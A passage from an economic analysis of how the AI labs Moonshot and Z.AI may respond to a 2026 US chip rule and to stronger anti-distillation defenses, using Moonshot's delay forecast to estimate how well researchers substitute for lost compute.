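| σ | Share of its compute the lab has left |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 (no substitution) | 50% |

A doubled interval means that Moonshot's researchers can't replace any of the lost compute if the company expects to lose half of it, but that they are a good substitute if it expects to lose five sixths. No one outside Moonshot seems to know the share, though the reported importance of foreign chips to K3 suggests that it is large. The forecast that sounds worst for the company may therefore be a fairly encouraging sign of how well its researchers can make up for lost compute.

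This calculation is rough. Moonshot's estimate was "12 months or more", and a longer interval would mean a lower σ. Part of the interval is the final training run, which takes longer on fewer chips however good the staff are. Moonshot may also expect to get new chips elsewhere, so its forecast might reflect a net loss smaller than the overseas compute it would lose. Outsiders could correct for most of this if they learned the dates and chip counts, which makes the episode a better test than R1 was.

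### Two changes at once

The chip rule and the stronger defenses against distillation came at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy, and a person familiar with Moonshot said this had slowed its work (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, nearly seven times the number it gave in February. If Moonshot's K4 is late, the cause could be a lack of chips, a lack of training data, or both.

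Differences between the two labs might help separate these causes. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips, while Moonshot depends on foreign ones. Both face the same defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the chip rule matters more, Moonshot should fall further behind its normal schedule than Z.AI does. If the defenses matter more, the delays should be similar. The 2007 study used the same reasoning with 10,000 firms, but with only two, one failed training run could spoil the comparison. Z.AI is also not fully insulated from the rule, which one of the sources expects to delay GLM-5.5.

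Z.AI also provided the best argument against a pessimistic reading. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, roughly three to four times as many. If that is true, Z.AI's researchers got much more out of a model that the company could already train and run.

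The claim comes from Z.AI, and a model with fewer parameters does not necessarily use less compute. For example, a model can pass each token through the same layers several times, which saves memory but not arithmetic. GLM-5.4 also came out four days after the rule took effect, so most of the work on it must have been done before then. The stopgap release may have been a response to the delay of GLM-5.5, but the model's design is not evidence of how quickly researchers adapt to the new rule.

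Moonshot reportedly responded mostly by looking for the same inputs elsewhere. According to Constantin, it has begun distilling models from Google and Meta, has stepped up its efforts to rent computing capacity in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, none of which replaces compute with researchers. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that experts quoted by AFP expected the country as a whole to respond similarly, with the tighter restrictions adding to Beijing's incentive to develop its own advanced chips.
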